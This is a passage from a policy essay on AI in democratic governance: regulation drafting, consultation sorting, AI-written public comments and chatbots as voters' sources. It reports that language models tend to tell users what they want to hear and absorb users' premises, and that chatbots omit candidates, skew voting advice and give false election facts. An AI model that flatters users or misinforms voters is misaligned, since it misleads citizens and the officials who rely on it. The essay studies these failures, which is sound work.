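Studies of general policy questions suggest that language models have a political lean. In *The Politics of AI* (2024), David Rozado collected policy recommendations for the United Kingdom and the European Union from 24 models and classed more than 80 per cent of the recommendations as left of centre. Models from different companies may also lean the same way. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, found that different models often gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions. Ministries that bought different products might therefore still receive much the same options.

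Neither study tested drafts of actual rules. Both used models that companies have since replaced, and a count of left-of-centre answers depends on where the researcher puts the centre. The instructions that officials give a model may also matter more than its usual lean. Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, writes in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) that language models tend to give answers that users want to hear, and that over a long exchange they may start to treat a user's premises as established fact. An official can slant the answers this way without noticing. Ascher advises agencies to put the same question to a model several times, since differing answers reveal uncertainty. Repeating the question helps against random error, but a model with a steady lean would give the same slanted answer each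 time.

### The Transportation Department's plan

In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write federal regulations with Google's Gemini model. At a demonstration the month before, a presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work of writing regulations and that staff could do the rest. At a later meeting, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said "We want good enough," according to the meeting notes. He set a target of 30 days from an idea to a complete draft ready for White House review, which he thought was feasible because Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft.

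The 80 to 90 per cent is a presenter's estimate, and it is unclear which part of the work is left. At the demonstration, the presenter entered a topic suggested by someone in the audience, and Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency announces a planned rule. One employee recalled that the actual legal text seemed to be missing. If officials choose the limits and exemptions and Gemini writes the pages of explanation around them, the officials largely keep control of the agenda. But Ascher quotes the law professor Bridget Dooling as saying, "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." Officials who leave the explanation to Gemini risk missing flaws in a rule, because people often discover that a rule doesn't make sense when they try to explain it in writing.

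The target also puts pressure on review. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers. In the proposer model, having fewer reviewers and more drafts makes each draft harder to amend. One employee concluded from the demonstration that the job would become proofreading. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to "having a high school intern that's doing your rulemaking" and warned that people would get hurt. Zerzan had called the department the "point of the spear" for the whole government, but four senior technology officials elsewhere in the administration knew of no plan to use AI for rulemaking at other agencies, and one dismissed the claim as marketing.

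The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) has since promised an extra round of public comment on rules that would cost the economy $100 million or more a year, under procedures that took effect on 27 May. The extra round gives outsiders another chance to press for changes, and it is compatible with the 30-day target, which covers only the time before White House review. An internal AI policy dated 26 August (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026) requires a qualified employee to review and validate AI results that go into a "final DOT action document". It is unclear whether a proposed rule counts as one, even though most of the options are eliminated at the proposal stage. The policy's effective date is also unclear, because the text still gives it as "JULY XX, 2026".

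According to one employee, the department had already used AI to draft a rule for the Federal Aviation Administration. The rule was unpublished in January, and no later report seems to have established what became of it. Without that rule, or another that the department acknowledges drafting with AI, outsiders cannot measure how much its staff change what Gemini writes.

### Deletion as the default

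The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) used AI to choose which rules to repeal. The Washington Post obtained a July 2025 presentation, excerpted in Public Citizen's *WaPo*, describing a tool that would analyse about 200,000 federal regulations and find about 100,000 to trim. DOGE wanted half of all regulations gone by January 2026. That deadline was hard to meet legally because officials generally have to write a new rule to repeal an old one, which typically takes a year, according to Government Executive (2025).

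There is a good case for using AI to search existing rules. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* argues that federal rules are now too numerous for a reforming government to see where change is most needed, and that AI can help staff find duplicates and rules that depart from their statutes. Used this way, AI would give officials more options than they could find by themselves.

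SweetREX, the tool DOGE presented to the housing department, was less neutral. It sorted each rule into keep, delete or partly delete. Lawyers would then review the suggestions, and agency staff would make the final decision. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD* quotes instructions to staff in which eliminations were "the default case". Anyone who disagreed had to record the objection and the reason for it in a spreadsheet.

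In the proposer model, rejecting a draft takes no effort and leaves the present policy in place. These instructions reversed both conditions inside the department. Deletions went forward unless a reviewer objected, and reviewers had to justify in writing each rule they wanted to keep. Staff could have had final authority over every line of the spreadsheet and still have let through deletions they would never have proposed.

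An elected president may order a search for rules to repeal, and a voter who supported him for that reason has no complaint about instructions that favor repeal. The agenda criterion concerns a narrower question, whether the people accountable for each repeal actually chose it and whether the public can see the instructions that framed the choice. Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, obtained these instructions through freedom-of-information requests, and the housing department's AI inventory does not list the tool.

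SweetREX's effect remains uncertain. According to Fox Business' *DOGE develops innovative AI tool to eliminate unnecessary federal regulations*, DOGE's presentation credited the tool with more than 1,000 regulatory assessments at the housing department and with writing "100% of deregulations" at the consumer finance bureau. These are the developer's own figures. A person familiar with the released documents told FedScoop that they don't show whether the housing department repealed or wrote any rule based on SweetREX's recommendations. However, Democracy Forward reports that the White House budget office has rolled out a SweetREX product for planning regulation.

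### A system that proposes changes to the law

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) plans to give AI a role at an earlier stage. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, the Cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office in April 2025 to build a system that connects all federal and local laws with court rulings, government procedures and public services. The system is meant to track the effects of laws daily and regularly suggest changes. The government expects it to speed up lawmaking by up to 70 per cent.

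The UAE is not a democracy. Hereditary rulers choose its president, so its citizens have no control of the agenda to lose, and the project shows only how citizens elsewhere could lose it. When a system drafts a rule on request, someone else has chosen the problem, but a system that monitors the statute book and suggests changes also chooses which problems to address. Deciding what it measures then becomes a political choice. If the system tracks how long it takes to license a business but not how often tenants lose their homes, it will keep proposing reforms to licensing, and housing law will seem to be working well.

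The UAE's later plans are more cautious than its first announcement. Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime* describes a January 2026 government white paper that prioritizes coherence in law over speed and proposes that AI draft legislation for humans to review. A democracy that copied the system could keep control of the agenda if legislators chose what the system measures and proposals from citizens and opposition parties reached the same committee on equal terms.

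### Legislators and their drafters

Legislators have begun to use AI in their work. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) reports that by late 2024, 20 per cent of staff in American state legislatures said they used it and another 40 per cent were considering it. It also mentions a French government model that helps parliament deal with amendments, and the first law that AI wrote entirely, which passed in Brazil in 2023.

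Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT for an ordinance to stop the city charging residents for stolen water meters. By his account, the draft included a 30-day deadline for replacing a meter, which he had not thought of. He revealed that ChatGPT had written the ordinance only after the council had passed it unanimously. The deadline may be an excellent idea, but it entered the law because ChatGPT included it in the draft, one councillor liked it and nobody else knew where it came from.

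Some politicians also use AI to help them decide. Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, said in 2025 that he often asked ChatGPT for a second opinion. This needn't weaken anyone's control if the politician has already formed an opinion and also hears from other people.

Whether such tools weaken legislators depends on what the tools replace. Small offices without policy staff have rarely written their own bills. In 2019, USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity found that American state legislators had introduced more than 10,000 bills over eight years that were copied almost entirely from model legislation, much of it written by companies and lobby groups. Schneier and Sanders would prefer a legislator who uses a trustworthy AI tool, under her exclusive control, to turn her principles into legal language over one who relies on lobbyists. A tool like that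 would also directly reduce the proposer's power by making bills easier to amend, because a backbencher can use it to find out what a leadership bill does and draft an alternative the same day.

They also see the opposite danger. If offices use AI mainly to write up the policies of party leaders or powerful interest groups, members will give up what independence they have. Exclusive control is also hard to achieve, because a legislator who rents a model can choose her prompts but not its training. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen raised this worry about the executive branch in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026). He pointed to Grok, a model that critics say gives answers in line with the opinions of its owner, Elon Musk. Different members listen to different lobbyists, but a hundred offices that depend on one model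 could all receive the same slant, and they would not notice it by comparing the answers they got.

A legislature can reduce this risk by giving members access to several AI models and keeping its own drafting lawyers. It can also test the tools by having members of opposing parties each ask for the strongest bill that serves their own aims. If one side regularly gets a weaker text, the tool is favouring the other side.

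### What administrative law still requires

American agencies write binding rules under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. An agency generally has to publish a proposal, take public comments, respond to the significant ones, and explain its final rule. Courts can strike down a rule as arbitrary if the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem, relied on factors Congress didn't intend it to consider, or gave reasons that contradict the evidence.

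Lawyers disagree about how much trouble AI drafting will cause in court. Lauren McFerran, director of a technology institute at the AFL-CIO, a trade union federation, told a panel covered by Government Executive that a judge may be unable to follow how an advanced system reached its result. In *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, Lee (2026) reports a similar warning from former federal officials. But in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, Jones and Ünel argue that nothing in the Act prohibits AI. They think a court is unlikely to ask how an agency produced a rule if the agency considers the evidence, answers the major comments and gives coherent reasons in the published text, although a judge who already has doubts may count heavy reliance on AI against the agency.

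Jones and Ünel seem to have the better account of how courts work, because judges have long been reluctant to probe officials' minds and instead examine their stated reasons. The law therefore only partly protects officials' control of the agenda. Jones and Ünel suggest that an agency is in a stronger legal position if AI offers three standards with the advantages of each, and officials choose one, than if AI offers a single standard and officials adopt it. But three options at 60, 65 and 70 on the line from 0 to 100 might fit that advice and still leave out everything the median legislator would like.

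According to Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, agencies must consider the relevant factors, respond to comments and defend any model they rely on, and they may not fully prejudge important questions. Ascher argues that an agency that merely proofreads what AI wrote meets none of these requirements, however good the text is, but acknowledges that no court has tested the argument.

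Even a strict court can only strike a rule down or send it back; it doesn't write a better one. Congress can annul a new rule by a special resolution, but it can't use the resolution to amend the rule. Both are therefore in roughly the same position as the legislature in the proposer model when it could only accept or reject. People can still move a draft towards 50 only during the agency's internal review and through public comments.

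Commenting on a rule is a weak substitute for being able to amend it. Jones and Ünel observe that agencies have essentially finished a rule before they invite comments, and that interest groups comment mainly to preserve their arguments for a lawsuit. Agencies sometimes skip the comment stage. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Agencies Lean Into Shortcuts for Public Comment Process* (2025) found that the Trump administration did so repeatedly, in one case to loosen limits on the water flow of showerheads. The most important review therefore happens inside the agency, where outsiders can see the least of it.

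### Disclosing what the AI wrote

Agencies could open that review to outsiders by disclosing their use of AI. Ascher argues in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* that the public may already have a right to some of this information, because courts require agencies to reveal the critical facts behind a proposed rule and the assumptions of any computer model they use. In a comment on a proposed civil service rule, his organisation asked whether the agency had used AI and, if so, which product, with what prompts, what the product wrote, and what staff did with the result. He concedes that the duty to disclose may not cover every use of AI, but an agency probably has to give a reasoned reply to such a comment.

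The outputs are the most useful item on this list. If an agency published the AI's first draft beside the final rule, anyone could count how many thresholds and exemptions its staff had changed. The Transportation Department's policy of deleting prompts and outputs after seven days makes this harder. Staff must first archive anything that counts as an official record, so the comparison depends on whether someone treats the first draft as a record.

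Information about the models is harder to get, sometimes even for the agency. Goodwin and Salem, in Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA*, explain that agencies mostly buy AI under rules for ordinary commercial goods, which make it hard to insist on learning how a supplier trained its model. Their example is SweetREX, which runs mainly on Gemini. They recommend a slower procedure that lets an agency negotiate for such information about AI it will use in rulemaking.

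Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes that agencies keep a file on each system, recording its purpose, tests and versions, and go through a new public process when changing the model effectively changes the rule it applies. He is more hopeful than most about the result. Rulemaking is already hard for outsiders to follow. A recent revision of one air-quality standard took three years to change a single number, drew 700,000 comments and came with a 200-page explanation. Courts, Congress and citizens could use AI to find the assumptions that matter in such a document. If he is right, AI will make drafts easier to challenge as well as easier to write.

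Critics benefit from lower costs only if they can see what they are challenging. A published first draft would show what staff changed, but not which options an official had excluded before the system wrote it. That information is in the prompts, so an agency that discloses its drafts should also publish the prompts.

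## Effective participation when AI sorts and writes public input

Outsiders can influence a draft rule mainly by commenting on it. Their participation is effective only if someone who can change the draft learns what they wrote. Governments have begun to use AI to sort comments, while campaigns and individual citizens use it to write them.

### How Consult sorts responses

The UK government runs 500 to 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Officials or hired consultants usually read some of the responses to find common themes, then record which themes every response raises. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes Consult, a tool from the government's Incubator for AI that does most of this work in two steps. Consult first groups all the answers to a question by topic and proposes a list of themes, which officials can edit.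 A language model then assigns each answer to one or more themes, so that officials can see how often each theme came up.

The Scottish Government ran the first live test of Consult in early 2025, on a consultation about regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The consultation received 2,207 responses. Six officials checked the themes that Consult had assigned and left them unchanged for 60 per cent of answers. Consult's F1 score, a common measure of how well a classifier performs, was 0.76 out of 1.

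F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (*P*) and recall (*R*), 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Precision is the share of the tool's theme assignments that the reviewers accept, and recall is the share of the reviewers' assignments that the tool also made. If a reviewer finds themes A and C in an answer and Consult finds only A, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.67. The Scottish figure is the average of these scores across answers.

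For example, suppose 100 of 2,000 people raise a theme, and precision and recall for that theme are both 0.76. Consult finds 76 of the 100, misses 24, and assigns the theme to 24 people who never mentioned it. The reported count of 100 is correct, even though Consult has misclassified 48 people.

Errors like these don't harm a ranking of themes if they fall at random, but if the 24 missed people have something in common, such as writing in a second language, the tool would regularly miss one group while its totals looked correct. A department can check for this by calculating recall separately for different groups of respondents.

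The theme rankings in the Scottish test were mostly stable after review. On the question the evaluation sets out in full, Consult counted the top theme in 318 answers and the second in 277. Review changed the counts to 250 and 329, so the two themes swapped places. On four of the six questions, one theme moved four or five places. Makinson and colleagues consider the overall effect on the rankings negligible.

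Consult was much worse than the reviewers at detecting that a theme was missing from the list. It used the label "Other" 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times, though some of their uses were mistakes. The officials later concluded that Consult's original list had covered most of the missing themes before they shortened it, so human editing was partly at fault. But the tool seldom restores a theme once it is off the list.

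This weakness matters because a consultation is not a vote, and one comment can be worth more than 300 letters that agree with each other. A nurse may point out that a proposed ban would also stop a treatment for burn scars, but in a count of themes her comment is one response in 2,207. The Scottish team partly made up for this. According to the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*, officials read every response and sometimes kept a less common theme because they thought it important.

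The score of 0.76 may also be too high. Reviewers saw Consult's labels before choosing their own and spent a median of 23 seconds on each answer, so they may have accepted some labels they would not have chosen on their own. But people don't agree perfectly either. In an earlier evaluation, two human reviewers scored 0.81 against each other.

### The water review

Consult's largest publicised test was for the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the water industry in England and Wales in 2025 and received 50,114 responses. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult sorted them in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. The experts had about 1.6 seconds per response, so they cannot have read them all. At the Scottish reviewers' pace, reading each response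 once would have taken about 320 hours.

The same press release describes Consult as at least as accurate as people. Consult agreed with at least one of two expert teams almost 83 per cent of the time, while the teams agreed with each other only 55 per cent of the time. This comparison favours Consult, because it had two chances to match a team and each team had only one. As an illustration, if a third human team agreed with each of the others 55 per cent of the time, and the two agreements were independent, it would match at least one of them about 80 per cent of the time (1 − 0.45²). The figure would be lower for real teams, because they tend to agree on easy answers and disagree on hard ones.

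The F1 scores are a fairer comparison because each compares a single pair. Consult scored 0.79 against one team and 0.82 against the other, and the teams scored 0.74 against each other. These scores are good evidence that Consult assigns common themes about as reliably as a trained person does, but they don't show how well it handles unusual arguments.

Respondents also received different kinds of attention. The Independent Water Commission (2025) had its policy experts individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and campaign groups, and used Consult for answers to its questionnaire. This is reasonable because long submissions usually contain more evidence, and officials probably favoured organisations before they had AI too. But a household, unlike a water company, could not count on an expert to read its argument, which is hard to reconcile with an equal opportunity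 to be heard.

Officials will probably read a smaller share of responses as Consult spreads. In May 2025, the UK government announced in *Government-built "Humphrey" AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* that departments would soon use Consult on major consultations without officials reviewing every response. Officials would still check the themes on a dashboard. The rollout has been slower than this announcement suggested. In *Consult* (2026), the government offers departments a waiting list and plans a full rollout across government in 2027.

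As a safeguard, planners in Cambridge have tried a tool that summarises each comment as a resident submits it and lets the resident correct the summary (MHCLG Digital, *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans*, 2026). The person who knows best what the comment means therefore checks the summary, at almost no cost to the council. But residents cannot see whether their point survives when software later merges thousands of summaries. To find out, a department could have staff read 300 responses without Consult, list every point that might justify changing the proposal, and count how many the dashboard shows.

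### The CiviClick emails

In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7 to 5 against rules that would have phased down gas heaters. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. Most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments. A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for advocacy campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company.

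Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that district staff contacted 172 of the people named on the emails to check whether they had sent them. Five replied. Two confirmed their emails, and three said they knew nothing about them. Even if those five were a random sample, three out of five would be compatible with a true share of forgeries anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent, and people who answer such a query may differ from those who ignore it. A Sierra Club campaigner later reached four more people on the list, and all four denied writing the emails.

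Other details are more suspicious. Several messages under different names came from a single CiviClick address, and one email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. The number of emails proves little, because CiviClick says it contacted more than half a million people, and 20,000 replies would be a response rate of about 4 per cent, which a real campaign might achieve.

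CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denies that the company used AI in this campaign, though it offers clients AI that personalises messages. The company also denies sending emails without people's consent. The Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) reports that 22 state and local officials asked prosecutors to investigate in March 2026. By June the district had analysed the emails' language and metadata and judged them suspect, but Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the district had not definitively concluded that AI wrote them. No later finding seems to have settled the matter.

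The effect on the vote is also unproven. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, and Klink said in a sponsored article that the platform "made the ultimate difference". But Klink was promoting his own campaign, and the board also faced opposition from almost 40 local governments and about 100 business and community groups. A federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any penalty on gas appliances in court. For the rules to pass, two of the seven members who voted no would have had to vote yes, and no reporting has identified a member whose vote the emails changed.

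Effective participation depends more on whether people agreed to the emails sent in their names than on whether AI wrote them. A resident who asks a chatbot to put her objection into good English has taken part, but one whose name appears under a letter she has never seen has not, even if a person typed it. Large-scale forgery also predates today's language models. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 federal internet rule were fake.

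AI makes forged letters harder to detect because it can word each one differently. Officials can still check whether a letter is real by writing back. In North Carolina, two county commissioners answered emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders knew nothing about them.

### When accurate sorting makes things worse

A tool that reads comments perfectly does not solve this problem. Suppose 2,000 residents write to an agency about a rule, 1,200 in favour and 800 against. A campaign then adds 20,000 letters against it. The tool correctly reports that about 5 per cent of letters support the rule, although 60 per cent of the people who wrote unprompted support it. Officials who read a few hundred letters themselves might notice something odd about the style or the addresses, but they probably won't if they see only a chart of themes.

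Honest campaigns cause a milder version of the same problem. Four campaigns by environmental and activist groups supplied 48,345 of the 50,114 responses to the water review, or 96 per cent. The Independent Water Commission stated where campaign responses had raised the numbers for a question and reported separately on campaigns that had not followed its questionnaire. Any department that uses Consult could do the same, and readers need that information to interpret a ranking of themes.

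### AI in ballot initiatives

In some countries and American states, citizens can put a proposal to a public vote by collecting enough signatures. David Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, calls these initiatives "safety valves" because they let voters act when representatives do not respond. He warns that AI could make initiatives cheap and frequent by drafting the law, finding likely signers and tailoring the campaign to each voter. He imagines a case in 2029 in which a group with hidden funders uses AI to qualify a mass-deportation measure for the ballot within days, and it passes with 58 per cent of the vote.

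The scenario is a hypothetical warning, and some parts of it are more likely than others. Officials can check signatures against the electoral register, so a campaign cannot invent supporters as easily as it can invent emails. It is more plausible that AI will make signatures cheaper to collect. Signature requirements keep proposals with little organised support off the ballot, and if signatures became cheap, a rich group could propose many more laws than voters have time to study. Voters can only accept or reject the text, so whoever directs the AI that drafts it also gains a proposer's power over what they vote on.

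Altman suggests watermarks on AI-generated content, AI platforms that serve the public interest, and independent audits of algorithms. A state could also require more signatures, but this would hurt volunteers who collect them by hand more than it would hurt a group with good software.

Making initiatives easier to launch could also strengthen citizens' control. In November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose to limit development in 40 of them. Of the 38 measures counted by September, 31 had reached the ballot through citizens' petitions, according to Planetizen's *What the tsunami of votes against data centers can teach planners*. Tom Sanchez, the planner who wrote it, suspects that residents often turned to the ballot because the ordinary planning process looked closed to them. He doesn't think AI caused their frustration. Help with drafting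 a measure and finding signers makes it easier for such residents to overrule officials who ignored them.

### Who gains when taking part is easy

The people who took part in public consultations were already unrepresentative before AI. Sanchez cites a study of 115 Californian cities in which speakers at public hearings were older, whiter, more often male and more likely to own their homes than the average resident. Online comments made it easier for carers, shift workers and disabled people to take part, and an AI system that explains a 200-page proposal and drafts a reply could help them further. Objecting to all AI-written comments in effect defends an arrangement that favours people with free time and a good education.

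Christopher Cabaldon, the California state senator who wrote the state's new law on AI comments, makes the opposing case in Planning Magazine. He argues that the effort of commenting used to show officials how much people cared, and that officials lose this signal if AI reduces the effort to zero. The signal was useful, but it was always distorted, because a retired homeowner can spare an evening to write more easily than a nurse on night shifts can.

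The people who were left out may not gain the most from AI tools. A British service called Objector scans planning applications for grounds to object and writes the letters and speeches. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) recounts that its founders had spent hundreds of hours opposing the conversion of a building near their home into a mosque. If the residents who use the tool most are those who already object to new housing, it will widen the gap between them and the people who would have lived there. An agency could check who benefits by asking commenters their age and whether they rent or own, and comparing the answers from before and after AI tools became common.

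### California's new law

Cabaldon's law, SB 1159, passed its final recorded votes 74 to 0 in the Assembly and 37 to 0 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). The governor signed it in September 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), an AI system is not a "person" who may comment under California's main laws on public participation. The law also bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted an agency. People may still use AI for their own comments if they write about as often as an ordinary person would.

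The ban draws the line in roughly the right place, at impersonation and volume. But it would not cover a campaign that put people's names on letters without using AI, though other fraud laws might. If CiviClick's denial is true, its critics would be left alleging that kind of campaign. The law also lets agencies use certain tools to detect AI, but according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the state law behind those tools covers audio, images and video, so they may not work on emails. Two civil liberties groups opposed the bill because they thought it created barriers to participation without doing much about fraud.

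### Identity checks, random samples and citizens' assemblies

The simplest identity check is a message that asks the supposed author to confirm a comment before the agency accepts it. This would stop a campaign from using strangers' real email addresses, but not from creating new ones. Stricter checks, such as proof of address, would stop more forgeries but also deter more real people, especially those who fear that their employer or the immigration authorities might see their comments. An agency can deter fewer of them by verifying identities privately and publishing comments without names. Identity checks cannot prevent a well-funded campaign from recruiting 20,000 real residents.

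Random samples solve that problem, because a campaign cannot choose whom the agency asks. If 1,000 randomly chosen residents answer a survey, the result is usually within about three percentage points of what all residents would have answered, provided that those who decline are not very different from those who answer. A survey also asks people directly, unlike the AI models that some researchers use to predict citizens' votes. But most respondents will have thought about the question for a minute or less, and the agency decides how to word it.

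A citizens' assembly gives a randomly chosen group time to hear evidence and discuss it. It produces better-informed advice than a survey but is far more expensive. Its organisers can narrow the question, as British Columbia did when it fixed the number of seats in the legislature. No government could hold an assembly for each of 600 consultations a year. Each assembly also leaves out nearly everyone, so it cannot replace a channel that is open to all.

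These methods work best together. Open comments are good for finding arguments and facts that officials have missed. Officials need only lightly check who sent the comments, because an argument's soundness doesn't depend on its sender, but they still need to check factual claims. When officials want to know how many people support a rule, they should survey a random sample and ignore the number of comments. Announcing this in advance would also give campaigns less reason to flood the agency. Assemblies suit the few questions each year that involve hard trade-offs and that elected politicians are willing to reopen.

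### Signs of erosion

Effective participation has eroded if public input stops changing the kinds of decisions it used to change. An assessor can compare proposals with final decisions for several years before and after a department adopts AI, and count the changes officials made because of public comments. A low count on its own proves little, since agencies often invite comments too late to make much difference. A fall after adoption would be more worrying, though a new minister or a different mix of proposals could also explain it.

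The assessor should also record how each successful argument reached the government. If every change came from meetings or from long submissions that experts read individually, the questionnaire would have become a formality for everyone else, even if the total number of changes stayed the same. In the Scottish case, the government published revised proposals after the consultation, but it had also met 71 beauty practitioners at two events, so the revisions alone don't show whether the written responses made a difference.

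A government can listen to a popular demand and still reject it. In the Independent Water Commission's interim summary, nationalisation was the most common theme in the answers to several questions, including the one about the government's role in directing the industry, where it appeared in 28 per cent of answers. Ministers had ruled out nationalisation before the review began. This is weak evidence that democratic control has eroded, because the respondents were self-selected and voters can punish ministers for the decision. AI did not cause the rejection, and the counts from Consult, the AI tool that sorted the answers, made the demand easier to see.

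The other sign of erosion is that officials stop reading the original responses. A dashboard like Consult's could count how many are opened by the officials who advise ministers. These officials lose nothing by skipping most of the 970 responses that one water campaign sent from a single template. But if they open none of the individually written responses, they depend entirely on the tool's list of themes and are unlikely to find out what it left off.

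Officials may also stop reading because they no longer believe the letters are real. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club told Planning Magazine that each wave of AI comments makes all comments less credible. An agency that received 20,000 suspect emails might give less weight to the next 200 genuine ones, and residents would then lose influence even if the fake emails never changed a vote. To test this, an assessor could give officials the same well-argued letter with and without a warning about recent fake comments, and ask how much weight they would give it.

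## Enlightened understanding when citizens learn about politics through AI

People can use a vote or a public comment well only if they have had a chance to learn which choice would serve their interests. They have long relied on newspapers, parties and friends to learn this, and some now ask a chatbot. A chatbot's answer can omit something the voter needs, contain false claims, or persuade the voter of a view that a fuller account would not support. An assessor has to test for each of these problems separately, because an answer can mislead by omission even when every sentence in it is true.

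### How many people ask AI about politics

Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10 per cent of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7 per cent in 2025, and that 1 per cent call them their main source. Its survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets is the largest on the subject, according to the University of Oxford. Use is highest among the young and people who already follow the news closely, so most users probably have other sources too. Press Gazette (2026) notes, however, that chatbot use for news did not rise in the UK or the US. In February 2026, 13 per cent of American adults told the Pew Research Center (2026) that they got news from chatbots.

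Fewer people seem to use chatbots for elections than expected to. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (Caucus AI, 2026) describes a May poll of 1,892 people in which 15 per cent of American voters planned to seek political information from chatbots. By late October, just before the midterm elections, only 8 per cent of voters told Pew that they had looked up election information this way (Wilkins, *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, 2026). A British survey cited by Anchor Change gives a much higher figure for elections in 2026, one in five adults, but it also counted AI search services. Surveys that ask only about chatbots miss people who read AI answers without asking for them, since Google now shows AI-written summaries above many of its search results.

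### What AI leaves out

In Reuters Institute figures from 27 markets, more than four in ten people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the original source. They make up only 4 per cent of everyone surveyed, compared with 19 per cent who say the same about search engines, but only 9 per cent use chatbots for news at all. People tend to overstate such habits, but the figures don't show that chatbot users have stopped reading the original news stories.

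Omissions from the answers are better documented. The States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested how ChatGPT and Google's AI answer common questions from voters. The two systems directed people to their state's official election website less than half the time. When asked who was running in a primary for governor, ChatGPT gave an incomplete list 88.9 per cent of the time, according to CyberScoop. The Center's research head, Thania Sanchez, worries that a voter who sees one Republican and one Democrat will conclude that nobody else is running. Leaving out candidates is similar to the power of whoever drafts the options for a council, except that voters can still see the missing names on the ballot paper.

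Voting advice depends even more on what the chatbot selects. Before the Dutch parliamentary election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority gave four chatbots the political views of invented voters and asked which party suited each one. In 56 per cent of cases the first choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks–PvdA, which together won 46 of the 150 seats. The chatbots hardly ever recommended some other parties, including the Christian Democrats, even when the voter's views matched the party's programme exactly. Such a voter would have missed the party that fitted her best without being told anything false about it.

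The BBC's *AI chatbots giving misleading voting advice in run-up to election* describes a similar test in Wales with six chatbots and three fictional voters. Some chatbots at first refused to say whom to vote for, but after further prompting all six recommended one or two parties to at least one of the voters. Some chatbots also named candidates who would not be on the ballot.

Real voters also ask for this kind of advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports on a liberal Democrat who wanted to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt out of the final round of a mayoral election. Claude gave her voter guides and described each race in detail, then advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over the council member Nithya Raman. Bass and Raman advanced to the final round instead of Pratt. The voter had set the goal herself and could read the sources, so asking Claude was closer to consulting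 a well-informed friend than to giving up her judgement.

Many Europeans already had voting advice applications, which collect each party's position on a list of statements before the election, ask voters for theirs, and calculate the match by a fixed rule. *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* points out that chatbots need less preparation and can adapt to a user's knowledge and language. However, an outsider can check a fixed rule more easily than a conversation. The best substitute for checking the rule is to repeat the Dutch test with an equal number of profiles for every party, and count how often the chatbot recommends each party first to that party's own supporters.

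### What AI gets wrong

The broadest test of accuracy is *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31 per cent, and 20 per cent had major problems with accuracy, such as invented details or outdated information.

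Tests from 2026 still find many errors. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on a study by Forum AI, which put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36 per cent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The failure rate rises to 90 per cent if poor choice of sources and bias are also counted. Before the Scottish election, the think tank Demos asked AI services about three real constituencies and received misinformation in response to 34 per cent of its questions, according to Anchor Change. Some answers wrongly said that voters needed identification at polling stations, which could deter someone from voting.

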